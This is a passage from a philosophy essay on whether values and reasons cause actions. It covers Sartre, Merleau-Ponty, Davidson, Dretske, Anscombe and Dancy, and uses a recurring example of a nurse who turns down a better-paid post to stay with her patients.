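The original project does not determine each act. Morriston compares it to a pattern in which some parts could change without spoiling the whole. A teacher's project makes it likely that he will write something on the blackboard, but it does not determine which word he writes or which piece of chalk he uses. Given his project and situation, his act is not a fluke, but he could have done something else that fitted equally well.

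A person can also abandon the original project at any time, and Sartre called the awareness of this "anguish". His gambler finds that yesterday's resolution to stop does not bind him today. In an earlier essay, Sartre discussed a young bride who was terrified that she would sit at her window and call out to passers-by like a prostitute. He thought she was terrified because she had correctly noticed that nothing in her character made this impossible, not because of something hidden in her upbringing.

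### What the argument leaves open

Tolstoy's Pierre Bezukhov challenges Dolokhov to a duel because he believes Dolokhov is sleeping with his wife. Morriston uses the story to explain psychological determinism, the view that a person's desires, beliefs and character cause him to act as he does. Pierre wants to defend his honour, thinks a duel will do it, and is hot-headed. A determinist says that, given all this, he could not have done otherwise. Sartre would say that the insult counts as a reason for a duel only because Pierre has made his honour an end.

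Even if that is right, it is hard to see how it excludes causes. The vindication of Pierre's honour lies in the future, but he is aiming at it now, and causal theorists will say that his aiming can have ordinary causes and effects. Morriston thinks Sartre probably did not confuse an end with the aiming at it, and offers a better interpretation: nothing a person is aware of can make her take it as a reason. However miserable the worker's life is, its misery does not include a comparison with a better life, so he has to make that comparison himself to evaluate his situation.

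This is a more interesting claim, but it covers only things the person is aware of. Morriston objects that something she is unaware of might cause her to choose the ends she does, such as subliminal advertising or post-hypnotic suggestion. A man who opens a window because of a hypnotist's instruction he has forgotten may sincerely say that he wanted some air. Getting air is his end, and it makes the stuffiness of the room a reason to open the window, but the hypnotist caused him to have that end.

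The objection applies even more strongly to brains. Hardly anyone is aware of their own brain states, so an argument about what people are aware of cannot show that brain states do not cause them to choose their ends. Sartre made a good case that a fact becomes someone's reason only in relation to an end, but he did not show that the end has no causes, so a determinist can accept his point.

### Merleau-Ponty and the weight of the past

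Maurice Merleau-Ponty attacked this theory of freedom in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). He considered a man who has felt inferior for twenty years. Sartre's theory implies that the man could stop feeling inferior today, but Merleau-Ponty replied that he is unlikely to. The man's past does not force him to go on feeling inferior, but it has given him habits that make some responses easy and others very hard. Sartre's argument suggests that a motive either compels people or leaves them completely free, whereas Merleau-Ponty thought that a motive can incline people without compelling them.

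The nurse's experience supports him. After twenty years on the wards, she can tell from the way a patient asks the time that he wants her to stay and talk. She did not decide this evening to notice such things and could not stop by tomorrow just by deciding to.

Sartre thought little of habit as an explanation. He called it silly to say that workers put up with hardship because they are used to it, since he thought the real reason was that they cannot imagine anything else. He could accept that the nurse will probably stay and talk, because her project makes some acts more likely than others. But that doesn't explain why she still has the project. If she is free to drop it at any moment, and having kept it so far doesn't make her more likely to keep it, then her keeping it for twenty years is an extraordinary coincidence. Merleau-Ponty can explain this easily, because in his view each year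 of nursing makes the next more likely.

A better defence starts by distinguishing freedom from power. Stephen Priest, who edited the anthology of Sartre's writings, stresses that for Sartre a person's freedom is absolute but her power may be very small. A resistance fighter under torture cannot walk out of the room, but he can choose to stay silent for another moment. The man with the sense of inferiority may be unable to feel confident by Friday, but he can begin to act differently. In *Being and Nothingness*, Sartre accepted that people are free only within conditions they did not make. For example, they speak a language they learned from others, and a medieval lord in Languedoc could not plan a defence with heavy artillery. Sartre argued that this did not limit the lord's freedom, because artillery had no place in the world in which he was choosing.

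These conditions come from other people and from history, but Merleau-Ponty argued that a person's own earlier choices become a condition too. If Sartre treats the man's sense of inferiority as a limit on his power, he has to admit that something in the past is holding the man back, whatever end he chooses today.

De Beauvoir's version of existentialism can accommodate this more easily. She wrote that becoming aware of one's freedom does not suppress one's instincts, desires, plans and passions. The philosopher Jonathan Webber argues that she thought projects settle like sediment as people act on them over the years. A settled project shapes what a person notices and feels without any fresh decision, and changing it takes time and effort. Webber also gives the early Sartre a more moderate reading than many critics do. On his reading, Sartre's central idea was that a person's character consists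 of the projects she pursues, and Sartre never thought that people simply decide from moment to moment how everything will seem to them.

This is a good answer to Merleau-Ponty, and it keeps the idea that things matter to people in light of their projects. But a project that has settled over twenty years and makes the nurse quick to notice loneliness closely resembles the standing dispositions that causal theorists count among the causes of action. It is presumably also a change in her brain.

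### Taylor and choosing without prior values

The philosopher Charles Taylor objected that if values come from choices, the most basic choices must be arbitrary. He took his example from Sartre's lecture *Existentialism and Humanism*. During the war, a student had to decide whether to join the Free French forces in England or stay with his mother, who lived only for him. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose. Taylor replied that the student was in a dilemma only because both his mother and his country had a claim on him before he chose. If his choice had given these claims their force, he could have escaped the dilemma by deciding that one of them did not matter. He could not do this, which suggests that at least some of what mattered to him did not depend on his choice.

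Morriston reaches a similar conclusion by asking why someone has one original project rather than another. If there is a reason, on Sartre's theory it is a reason only in light of some further project, and the same question arises about that project. If there is no reason, the choice seems to be chance, and Sartre did not want freedom to look like the random swerving of an atom. He replied that an original project is "beyond all reasons". On this defence, we call something chance when it lacks an explanation we were entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a reason for the thing that makes other things reasons.

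Morriston objects that if it makes no sense to ask why a person has this original project, she should not feel anguish at being unable to justify it. Yet Sartre emphasised that anguish. Morriston also doubts that people can simply choose what to value. Someone who sees no point in a philanthropist's generosity cannot decide to find it admirable, or if he can, he does so by relying on other things he already values.

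One of de Beauvoir's two replies is that nobody can criticise a person's existence as pointless from outside all human projects, because "useful" and "useless" have meaning only within them. This may be so, but Taylor's student already has attachments and is asking which of them should take priority, not what the point of existence is.

De Beauvoir's other reply is more promising. She denied that people may choose whatever they like, and held that anyone who wants to give his life a meaning must first will freedom, his own and other people's. She wrote that in the light of this project "situations are graded and reasons for acting are made ...". Anyone who has ends has some reason to protect his ability to pursue them, but a further argument is needed to show that he must also care about a stranger's freedom. And if everyone must value freedom whatever else they choose, freedom is one value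 that does not depend on anybody's particular choice, which is part of what Taylor wanted Sartre to admit. Valuing freedom does not tell the student what to do, since he could serve it by fighting the Germans or by refusing to let his mother's life be ruined.

If Webber is right that projects settle gradually, defenders of Sartre can drop the idea that anyone ever chooses from nothing. The student has loved his mother since before he could choose anything, and he learned to care about France from the people around him. He may later revise one of these attachments in the light of the other, and he will have reasons for doing so, which answers the charge of arbitrariness. But on this view he did not choose the projects he began with, and Morriston observes that an original project nobody chose would differ little from what a determinist calls character.

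## The view that values act only through mental states

Causal theorists of action think that the nurse's caring about her patients is one of the causes of what she does. They can agree with Sartre that a fact moves her only in light of something she cares about. They add that her caring is a state she is in, with causes and effects like any other state. The worth of looking after the sick affects her behaviour only through this state. So they reject only the fourth claim of the problem about values, and only as it applies to valuing.

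This is now the majority view, but it was unpopular in the 1950s. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, many philosophers then were convinced that reasons could not be causes of anything. They thought that even the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not identify his decision as a cause of his kneeling. The history credits Donald Davidson with overturning this consensus, so that people now often treat the causal view as obvious.

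### Davidson's "because"

Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), did most to undermine the view that reasons are not causes. He argued that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. Pro attitudes range from a lifelong love of children to a sudden wish to touch someone's elbow. Davidson counted values among them, but only insofar as they are attitudes of the agent. He called the attitude and the belief together a primary reason. The nurse has one if she values looking after her patients and believes that turning down the better-paid post will let her go on doing it.

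A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Turning on the light and alerting the prowler are the same action, but his wish for light explains it only under the first description. Similarly, if the nurse's refusal means that the post goes to a colleague she dislikes, her concern for her patients explains why she stayed, but not why she did the colleague a favour.

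Suppose that the new post is in another city and that the nurse dreads moving house. She then has a second primary reason to refuse, because she wants to avoid a move and believes that refusing will spare her one. If she refused only out of dread, it is false that she refused because she values her patients, even though she does value them and believes that refusing will keep her with them. Something other than justification must distinguish the reason she acted on from the reason she merely had, since both make refusing sensible from her point of view. Davidson's answer was that the dread caused her refusal and the valuing did not.

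Davidson did not claim to have proved this. According to Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, his main argument is that there is no real alternative. A. I. Melden had suggested one, that we explain an action by putting it in its context. For example, a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn, knowing that he ought to signal, is signalling. Davidson replied that this does not tell us why the driver raised his arm. The driver had a reason to signal, but he might have been waving to a friend on the pavement. Other philosophers have since offered non-causal accounts designed to avoid this reply, and Davidson's argument is only as strong as the case against them.

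Asking what the nurse would have done without the dread can help identify her real reason, but it can also mislead. If she would have accepted the post had it not required a move, then her concern for her patients was not enough to keep her. But perhaps the dread made her refuse at once, before her concern had any influence, though that concern would have kept her if she had hesitated. In that case she would have refused even without the dread, yet the dread is what moved her. This supports Davidson, because it suggests that her real reason depends on what actually produced the refusal.

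People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Davidson imagined someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The poisoner would rather think he acted out of pity, but he may be mistaken. The nurse is similarly tempted to think she refused for her patients' sake and to forget about the removal van. If only one of her attitudes caused the refusal, there is a fact about which one did, and she can be wrong about it.

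Some critics objected that a cause has to be an event, but valuing her patients is a state the nurse has been in for years. Davidson replied that standing conditions can be causes too, as when a bridge collapses because its steel was brittle. Some event must also have set off the collapse, but we can cite the brittleness without knowing what that event was. In the nurse's case, the event was presumably hearing the offer. Davidson thought his critics had missed such events because they were looking for a twinge or an inner prod, when the event can be as ordinary as a driver noticing his turn coming up.

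Another objection was that causes fall under laws and reasons do not. There is no law that nurses who value their patients turn down better-paid posts, and many devoted nurses accept them. Davidson agreed, but he thought that a causal claim requires only that some law covers the two events under some description. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of the *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of the *Tribune*, the law that covers them need not mention page numbers. Likewise, the law that covers a nurse's refusal may be about neurons. Davidson later made this idea part of anomalous monism, his theory of mind and body, and critics have asked whether the theory allows the nurse's valuing her patients to play any causal role in her refusal.

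In *Are Reasons Causes?*, McGinn argues that neither a belief nor a desire has any power over action by itself, so it would be magic if the pair did. A man who wants to keep dry won't take an umbrella unless he believes that umbrellas keep off the rain, and the belief won't make him take one unless he wants to keep dry. Beliefs and desires don't each contribute some force, as two people do when they lift a heavy object together. But many ordinary causes work only in combination. A reader of the essay replied that neither hydrogen nor oxygen has any tendency to produce water by itself.

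### Goals that do not exist yet

The nurse wants to get a patient home by Friday. His being home on Friday cannot cause what she does on Tuesday, but causal theorists say that her present thought of it can. Engineers had already built machines in which a present state directs behaviour toward a later result. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published a short paper that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

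In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) thought that scientists had given up on purpose for a bad reason, which was the belief that it involves a cause that comes later than its effect. Their paper explained purposeful behaviour without backward causation, by negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next. A torpedo that seeks its target works like this, and so does a person raising a glass of water to her lips. She chooses the purpose without instructing each muscle how far to contract, and the movements follow and correct themselves on the way.

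A thermostat is a simpler example. Suppose that someone sets one to 20 degrees in a room at 17. Every ten minutes it measures the temperature, subtracts the result from 20, and runs the heater just enough to close half the gap:

| Time | Room (°C) | Gap from 20 | Warming in the next ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 17 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4.10 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4.20 | 19.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
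| 4.30 | 19.625 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

If someone opens a window and a room with its thermostat set to 20 degrees cools to 16, the gap becomes 4 degrees and the heater works harder. At each moment, the heater responds to the dial's current position and the thermometer's current reading, not to the room's future state.

This kind of explanation works even if the goal is never reached. Suppose the room also loses 0.3 degrees through the walls every ten minutes. It will then settle at 19.4 degrees, where adding half of the 0.6-degree gap exactly replaces the lost heat. The room never reaches 20, but the setting of 20 still explains why it stays at 19.4 and not at 15. In the same way, the nurse's thought of her patient at home can explain why she booked the physiotherapist, even if he falls on Thursday and never gets there.

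Feedback can also move a system away from its goal. If the device could cool as well as heat, and changed the temperature by two and a half times the gap, it would take the room from 17 to 24.5 degrees and then down to 13.25, each time ending further from 20. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared machines that overshoot like this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

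In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin denies that the usual picture, in which earlier causes produce later effects and future goals cannot cause behaviour, applies to systems with negative feedback. The heater and the room do affect each other, so calling either one simply the cause of the other would be misleading. But the table shows that each step runs forward in time. The temperature at 4.00 affects the heater, which affects the temperature at 4.10. The circle appears only in a diagram that leaves out the times. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* distinguishes more helpfully between two ideas that people confuse when they talk of a "final cause". Feedback illustrates one of them, which breaks no rule of science.

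### What the thermostat does not have

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has none of the four things that Scheffler required for valuing. It has no beliefs about the worth of warm rooms and no feelings when a room gets cold, so it can't find such feelings fitting, and it does not treat the cold as a reason to act. Someone else chose its setting, and it cannot question that choice, whereas the nurse can ask whether getting her patient home by Friday is a good idea. She may change her mind if his flat turns out to be damp.

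Stephen Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* distinguishes two kinds of agent. Some care only about the outcome, and their behaviour is by nature a sensible way of getting it. Others act for reasons, which means they are aware of their reasons as reasons and this awareness partly causes their actions. On this account, besides having a target and a way of measuring how far off she is, the nurse must see her patients' need as counting in favour of staying.

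The loop also fits some values badly because it always works by closing a gap. Frankl complained that theories of drives make people seem to act to relieve their own tension, and the same complaint could be made about feedback. The thermostat has nothing more to do once the room reaches 20 degrees, but the nurse still values her patients on an evening when they are all comfortable. Similarly, someone who values honesty is not trying to reach a certain quantity of it. A theorist could answer that a value is a lasting source of targets, so the nurse gets a new one whenever a patient needs something. That is plausible, but then the loop explains how she pursues each target, and her valuing explains why she has these targets rather than others.

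Feedback explains how behaviour can be directed at something that does not exist yet, without effects running backward in time, but it does not explain how the content of the nurse's attitude makes any difference to what she does. Her attitude is about these patients and their being looked after, and feedback does not show why that matters to her behaviour.

### Dretske on what sets off a movement and what set it up

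Something that has a meaning can have effects that don't depend on that meaning. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would have broken even if they had meant something else or nothing at all. If a state of the nurse's brain moves her legs because of its electrical properties, the fact that the state is about her patients may seem just as irrelevant to the movement.

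Dretske's solution was to distinguish triggering causes from structuring causes. The triggering cause of a movement is the event that sets it off. The structuring cause is whatever arranged things so that an event of this kind has that effect. Some thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, which turns on the furnace. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The bending strip turns on the furnace, rather than opening the garage door, because an electrician wired it to the furnace. The electrician did this because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. So what the strip indicates helps to explain why the furnace comes on, even though only its shape closes the circuit.

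Dretske thought that learning can give a brain state an effect on behaviour because of what the state indicates. Suppose a student nurse had a brain state that tended to occur when a patient near her was lonely. At first the state had no particular effect on her movements. Sometimes she happened to go over when it occurred, the patient brightened, and she became more likely to go over the next time. Eventually the state made her walk across the ward. It acquired this effect *because* it indicated loneliness. If it had indicated that the patient was asleep, going over would have turned out badly and she would have learned to stay away. Dretske gave a similar account of desires, in which the results that rewarded an animal's past movements help to explain why it makes them now.

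This gives content a role without adding another force that moves her. On Tuesday evening, the nurse's brain state is enough to set her walking, and what that state is about helps explain why it has that effect. What the state indicated influenced her own development, whether or not anyone else took an interest, whereas what the thermostat's strip indicates matters only because the electrician noticed it and had a use for it.

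A critic may object that the nurse's learning happened years ago, so it cannot help content to have any effect on Tuesday. An exact duplicate of the nurse that came into existence by accident this morning would cross the ward just as she does, though it had never learned anything. Dretske can accept this but deny that we could explain the duplicate's movement in the same way. We do explain present events by how things came to be arranged. An electrician's work is part of why a house is warm tonight, even if she has retired. But this does not answer a critic who insists that the content of the nurse's attitude must have an effect at the moment she acts. Dretske has not shown that it does, and the argument that physical causes exclude mental ones is meant to show that it can't.

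His theory also works better for some values than others. It fits a nurse who learned to notice loneliness by dealing with lonely people. It is harder to apply to a man who reads a book about factory farming and gives up meat the next day, because no reward has had time to connect his new concern with his shopping. The man presumably relies on abilities he learned earlier, such as following an argument and keeping a resolution, but learning by reward is far from enough to explain how these combine to produce a new value.

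On Dretske's account, the world outside the nurse helped to make her what she is, because real patients were lonely and brightened. She could see and hear them brighten, and this would have trained her in the same way whether or not there are independent values of the kind Hartmann believed in. So a defender of the summons view can't infer from her training that the good itself shaped her.

### When the nurse is wrong

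When the nurse visits a man who would rather read, she acts on a mistake. Causal theorists can use such mistakes to argue generally that an agent's attitudes are what explain a choice. An example is the earlier case in which the hospital is about to transfer all the nurse's patients without telling her.

1. If her patients will stay and go on needing her, she turns down the post.
2. If they are about to leave, and she has no idea of this, she turns it down in exactly the same words.
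3. Her valuing and her beliefs are the same in both cases. The good that she hopes to do by staying is present only in the first.
4. So the good is not needed to produce her refusal, and her valuing and beliefs are enough without it.

The argument also applies to mistakes about what is good. Suppose the sort of honour for which Pierre challenged Dolokhov to a duel is worthless. Pierre would still have challenged him, because he thought it was worthwhile. Davidson similarly argued that your stepping on my toes explains why I step on yours only if I believe you did it, and that this belief explains what I do whether it is true or false.

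Some philosophers go further and say that a person's real reason is always a fact about her own mind. Stout (2004) gives a good argument against this in *Internalising Practical Reasons*. A football referee ought to blow the final whistle when 90 minutes of play are up. If he blows it after 85 minutes because he has misread his watch, he has made a mistake. But if the rule were to blow it when he *believes* that 90 minutes are up, he would have followed it. So he takes the time as his reason, not his belief about the time. Similarly, the nurse's reason for staying is that her patients need her. She would be strangely self-absorbed if her reason were that she believed they did.

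A causal theorist can accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal theory is compatible with the view that reasons are what a person's mental states represent, not the states themselves. The nurse's reason is then what she believes, and the cause is her believing it. Stout objects that, on this account, reason plays no part after the belief has formed and so does not guide the process that turns the belief into behaviour. He thinks the facts themselves help to explain action causally, much as the distance between two bodies, without pulling them together, helps to explain the force between them.

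A smoke alarm also goes off when someone burns toast, but when the house is on fire, the fire explains why the alarm is ringing. Similarly, a competent referee checks his watch, so if the 90 minutes had ended later, he would have blown his whistle later. The nurse talks to her patients and reads their notes, so if they had stopped needing her, she would probably have found out and might have left. In these cases, the facts help explain what people do.

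But a fire sets off an alarm only through smoke that reaches the detector, and the time affects the referee only through his watch and what he makes of it. If the watch is wrong, he still goes by it. The possibility of error therefore supports only the limited claim that the world affects an agent's actions through her mental states, not the claim that the world is irrelevant to what she does. Her patients' need can affect her this way because it has effects she can see. It is much less clear how the *worth* of meeting that need could do so, if worth is something beyond the need and the relief she can observe.

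### The climber who lets go

Davidson raised a serious difficulty for his own theory in "Freedom to Act", ten years after the article. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought of this so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire and belief are a primary reason for letting go, and they caused his hand to open. But he did not let go intentionally, and he may not have done anything at all.

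Something similar could happen to the nurse if the thought of leaving her patients upset her so much that she dropped the telephone, and the caller took this as a refusal. Her valuing would have caused her to lose the post, but she would not have turned it down. So for a value to steer a choice, it has to cause the fitting behaviour in the right way, and a causal theorist should be able to say what that way is.

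Philosophers call cases of this kind deviant causal chains. In one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a nephew is driving to his uncle's house to murder him for his money. On the way he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Unlike the climber, the nephew is doing things on purpose, such as steering and using the pedals, but these actions don't cause the death in the way he planned. So a natural reply, which Speaks mentions, is that an intended result must come about more or less according to the agent's plan.

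This reply does not help with the climber, because opening one's hand hardly needs a plan. For such simple movements, Speaks mentions a different reply: the agent's attitudes must go on guiding the movement. This guidance could work as it does in the thermostat. Someone deliberately lowering a load on a rope, for example, lets out more rope if the load is moving too slowly and grips harder if it is moving too fast. The climber's nervousness does not adjust his movement in this way. If his fingers had opened only halfway, neither his desire nor his belief would have opened them the rest of the way.

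However, some movements are too quick to correct. Rosenblueth and his co-authors noted that a frog probably strikes at a fly too fast for its eyes to affect the movement once it has started. Saying "no" into a telephone may take almost as little time. So guidance can't always require correcting a movement while it is happening. It may be enough that the details of the movement depend on the details of what the agent is aiming at. If the nurse had meant to say "yes" or "not until June", different sounds would have come out. The movement of the climber's hand does not depend on the details of his desire. If he had wanted to lower the man gently, and the thought had unnerved him just as much, his hand would have opened just as suddenly. This condition therefore excludes the climber, though it may not exclude every stranger case.

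Davidson gave up hope of completing the definition. In the introduction to his essays, he wrote that "Freedom to Act" contradicts an optimistic footnote in the 1963 article about finding sufficient conditions for intentional action. The philosopher Alvin Goldman thought scientists should find out what the right way is. Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as mysterious as that of the people he criticised.

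I do not think the climber shows that the nurse could act on her value without its causing anything, which is what Davidson's opponents need. The case shows only that being caused by a matching desire and belief is not enough to make something an action. A similar problem arises for seeing. Most people accept that a woman sees a clock only if the clock causes her visual experience, but the clock can also cause that experience in the wrong way. For example, a brain surgeon who notices the clock might stimulate her brain so that she has an experience exactly like seeing it. Philosophers have found it hard to say what the right way is here too, but few of them conclude that the clock plays no part in her seeing it.

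### Where the agent went

A different objection is that the causal theory leaves out the nurse as an agent. Her valuing causes her lips to move, and this seems to happen inside her while she looks on. Melden complained that such a person would be "a helpless victim" of her own desires. Davidson replied that this assumes every cause is somebody or something acting on her. A state of the nurse can cause her to speak without being a separate agent controlling her, and because that state is also her reason for speaking, she speaks intentionally.

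In a 1992 article, the American philosopher David Velleman accepted that actions have mental causes but thought that Davidson had left something out. In one of his examples, a man goes to meet an old friend to settle a minor quarrel. The friend makes some careless remarks, the man answers more and more sharply, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had made him want to end the friendship, and that this desire had caused his sharp replies. The replies served his desire, but he may well feel that his resentment was speaking, rather than he himself. Velleman concluded that because a person can disown any ordinary desire, such desires do not "add up to the agent's being involved".

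He then looked for an attitude that nobody could disown while acting as an agent, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If a man steps back from his resentment and asks whether it gives him good reason to end the friendship, this desire is already moving him. When it strengthens one of his other motives, he takes part in what he does. Michael Bratman instead proposes people's policies about which of their desires to treat as reasons. These policies help to make someone the same agent over many years, so Bratman thinks they represent where that person stands.

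Alfred Mele replies that no desire could be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. He also thinks Velleman has exaggerated the problem. The man who lost his temper did take part in the quarrel, but badly, without knowing what he was doing. Mele suggests calling this the problem of the *shrinking* agent. The causal theory was supposed to explain what it is to act intentionally, so its failure to describe people at their most self-controlled is no reason to reject it.

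This is a good answer to Velleman, but some critics also worry about simpler actions. McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, points out that bears and giraffes move themselves without reflecting on their motives. If it is puzzling how a movement caused by a desire can be the nurse's own, it is just as puzzling when she reaches for a biscuit. McAdam compares a person to a football team. When a quarterback throws the ball and a receiver carries it into the end zone, the *team* scores, because the rules give those players the job of scoring for it. In his view, desire likewise has the job of tracking what is good for the whole animal and moving the animal towards it. So when a desire causes someone to move, she is moving herself.

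The obvious difficulty is that a footballer is already an agent and a desire is not. A stomach is perhaps a closer comparison, since it also does a job for the whole animal, but digestion is not something a person actively does. McAdam can reply that a stomach does not have the job of producing behaviour. That explains why digestion isn't an action, but blinking at a puff of air is behaviour that protects the eyes, and it isn't an action either. He would have to add that desire responds to what the animal takes to be good, whereas the blink happens whatever the animal thinks. The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby rejects this whole approach in *Agency and Alienation*, arguing that we should stop looking for an agent among the workings of the mind and recognise the agent's place in the world she inhabits.

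Values give the causal theorist a better reply to Velleman than desires in general do. The nurse may well disown her dread of moving house. She might call it silly, try to talk herself out of it, and be annoyed to find that it had caused her decision. It would be much odder for her to disown her concern for her patients, since on Scheffler's account she already thinks the work good and finds her feelings about it fitting. If this concern caused her refusal in the right way, it is hard to see what more she could have contributed. Some people who reject a value they grew up with, such as obedience to their father, find that it still moves them, but they no longer value obedience in Scheffler's sense because they have stopped believing that it is good.

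## The view that reasons explain actions without causing them

Davidson argued that if the nurse refused out of concern for her patients, that concern must have caused her refusal, because nothing else seemed able to make it her reason. Some philosophers think something else can. They accept that events in her brain set off the nerves that moved her lips. But they think a friend who asks why she refused wants to know what she was aiming at, or what she saw in refusing, and that the answer doesn't name another cause. If they are right, her value can steer her choice without being a cause alongside the events in her brain, and claim 2 of the problem about values, that only what causes behaviour steers it, is false.

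Hartmann and Frankl also reject claim 2, but their summons view is about what values are. The view in this section is only about how reasons explain actions, and it leaves open what makes anything worth doing. Someone could accept it and agree with Sartre that nothing is valuable until somebody cares about it. Someone could also reject it and still believe in Hartmann's timeless values, holding that people's awareness of those values causes what they do.

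### Anscombe's question "Why?"

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In this sense of the question, a person who answers it gives her reason for acting. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, describes three ways in which the question can fail to apply:

- The person did not know that she was doing the thing. A man who sprays grass killer on his lawn, thinking it is weed killer, cannot say why he is spraying grass killer. He can say why he is spraying the lawn, so for Anscombe, as for Davidson, it matters how we describe the action.
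- The movement was involuntary, like the jerk that people's bodies sometimes give as they fall asleep.
- The answer gives only evidence or a cause. Someone who knocked a cup off the table because she was startled has said what made her do it, but she had no reason to do it.

Someone who answers "No particular reason" when asked why they did something still accepts the question, just as someone who answers "none" accepts the question of how much money is in their pocket. So Anscombe thought that people can act intentionally without acting for a reason.

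Anscombe called being startled a mental cause, meaning something a person saw, felt or thought that led to what she did. She distinguished mental causes from motives, which she divided into three kinds. Some look forward, as when the nurse makes a telephone call to get a patient home. Others look back, as when a man kills someone because that person killed his brother. The brother's death is in the past, like a cause, but Anscombe thought it was a reason because the killer sees it as a harm and means to do harm in return. The third kind of motive, such as friendship, puts an action in a certain light. Anscombe thought that when we say a man's love of truth caused him to speak up, we mean that he spoke up "in that he loved the truth". Valuing something seems closest to this third kind. If so, saying that the nurse refused because she values her patients describes what sort of refusal it was.

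In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down, operating a pump, filling a house's water tank and poisoning the people who live there. Each description after the first gives his reason for doing what the previous one describes, and all of them are true of what he is doing now. If he knows about the poison but is only doing his job, he is not poisoning anybody intentionally, though his arm moves in the same way.

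Anscombe thought that the difference lies in what the man understands himself to be doing. Her example is a shopper who carries a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say butter but the shopper comes home with margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, and the detective's is in what he wrote. A person's knowledge of her own intentional action is like the shopper's list, because what she does is supposed to match it. Singh explains that, for Anscombe, this knowledge makes the movement the action that it is, much as a design makes some bricks a house, without causing the movement.

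This let her explain the case of Davidson's climber, whose wish to be rid of the other man makes him lose his grip. She thought Davidson would never find the "right" way for a desire to cause an action. Whatever causal connection he found, she wrote, we could still ask, "But was the act done for the sake of the end?" Davidson does need to answer that question, but the fact that people can always ask it doesn't show that no causal connection could settle it. Before people knew any chemistry, they could have asked whether a liquid made of hydrogen and oxygen was really water, even though it was.

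Anscombe's view also makes it very hard to be wrong about one's own reasons. Singh accepts that Anscombe must deny that a person who sincerely cites one reason could really have acted on another. The nurse who refused only out of dread might sincerely say that she did it for her patients. Anscombe would then call the dread a mental cause and still count the patients as the nurse's reason. But a year later the nurse might admit that she had been flattering herself. If Anscombe is right, the nurse had no mistake to discover, and anyone who sincerely believes that she acts on her values does so.

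Browne (2018), in *Acting for a Reason*, argues that most commentators misread Anscombe and Wittgenstein as sharply opposing reasons to causes, though Anscombe's own summary of *Intention* contains the sentence "A motive is not a cause at all." He thinks they were really objecting to the demand for a general theory of what acting for a reason consists in. On his approach, we can say what acting for a reason is only by describing examples, such as following a signpost or obeying an order, and following a signpost may well be a causal process.

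### Dancy and reasons that are false

Jonathan Dancy objected to Davidson's view of what a reason is. The nurse's patients need her, and that need favours her staying. If people's reasons were instead their beliefs or wishes, such as the nurse's belief that her patients need her or her wish to help them, then nobody would ever act for a reason that favours the action. Dancy thought that any good theory must allow people to act for good reasons, so the nurse's reason has to be the need itself.

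Dancy also rejected the causal theorists' compromise, on which her reason is what she believes and the cause is her believing it. Browne sets out his argument:

1. A causal explanation can cite only what is really the case. A short circuit cannot explain a fire if there was no short circuit.
2. An explanation that gives a person's reason can cite something false.
3. So explanations that give reasons are not causal.

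Browne's example is a woman who turns left because the sign pointed left, when in fact it pointed right. Similarly, Dancy would say that the nurse stayed because her patients would go on needing her, even if the hospital was about to transfer them all. He thought her reason explains her choice in the same way whether or not it is true.

This is how Dancy dealt with people who act on something false, but many philosophers dislike the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Peter Unger, who thought it inconsistent to say that a man's reason for hurrying was that a shop was about to close, and then to add that the shop wasn't about to close. Some say that a person who acts on a false belief has only an apparent reason. A defender of Dancy could remove the oddity by saying that the man's reason was, as he thought, that the shop was about to close. But then the explanation seems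 to depend on his having thought so, which is a fact about his mind and may well be a cause.

The American philosopher Wayne Davis asks how something that is not a fact can explain why an action occurred. Kieran Setiya, another causal theorist, points out that whenever someone acts for a reason, she also acts because she believes it. The causal theory explains this connection by treating the belief as what causes her to act, while Dancy has to accept the connection as a brute fact.

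Dancy also had little to say about Davidson's challenge. He thought that the reason a person acted on differs from other reasons she had only in being the one in light of which she acted. That is true, but it is what Davidson wanted explained. So Dancy makes a good case that the nurse's reason is her patients' need and not a state of her mind, but his argument from false reasons does not rule out her state of mind as a cause of her action.

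### Sehon's test

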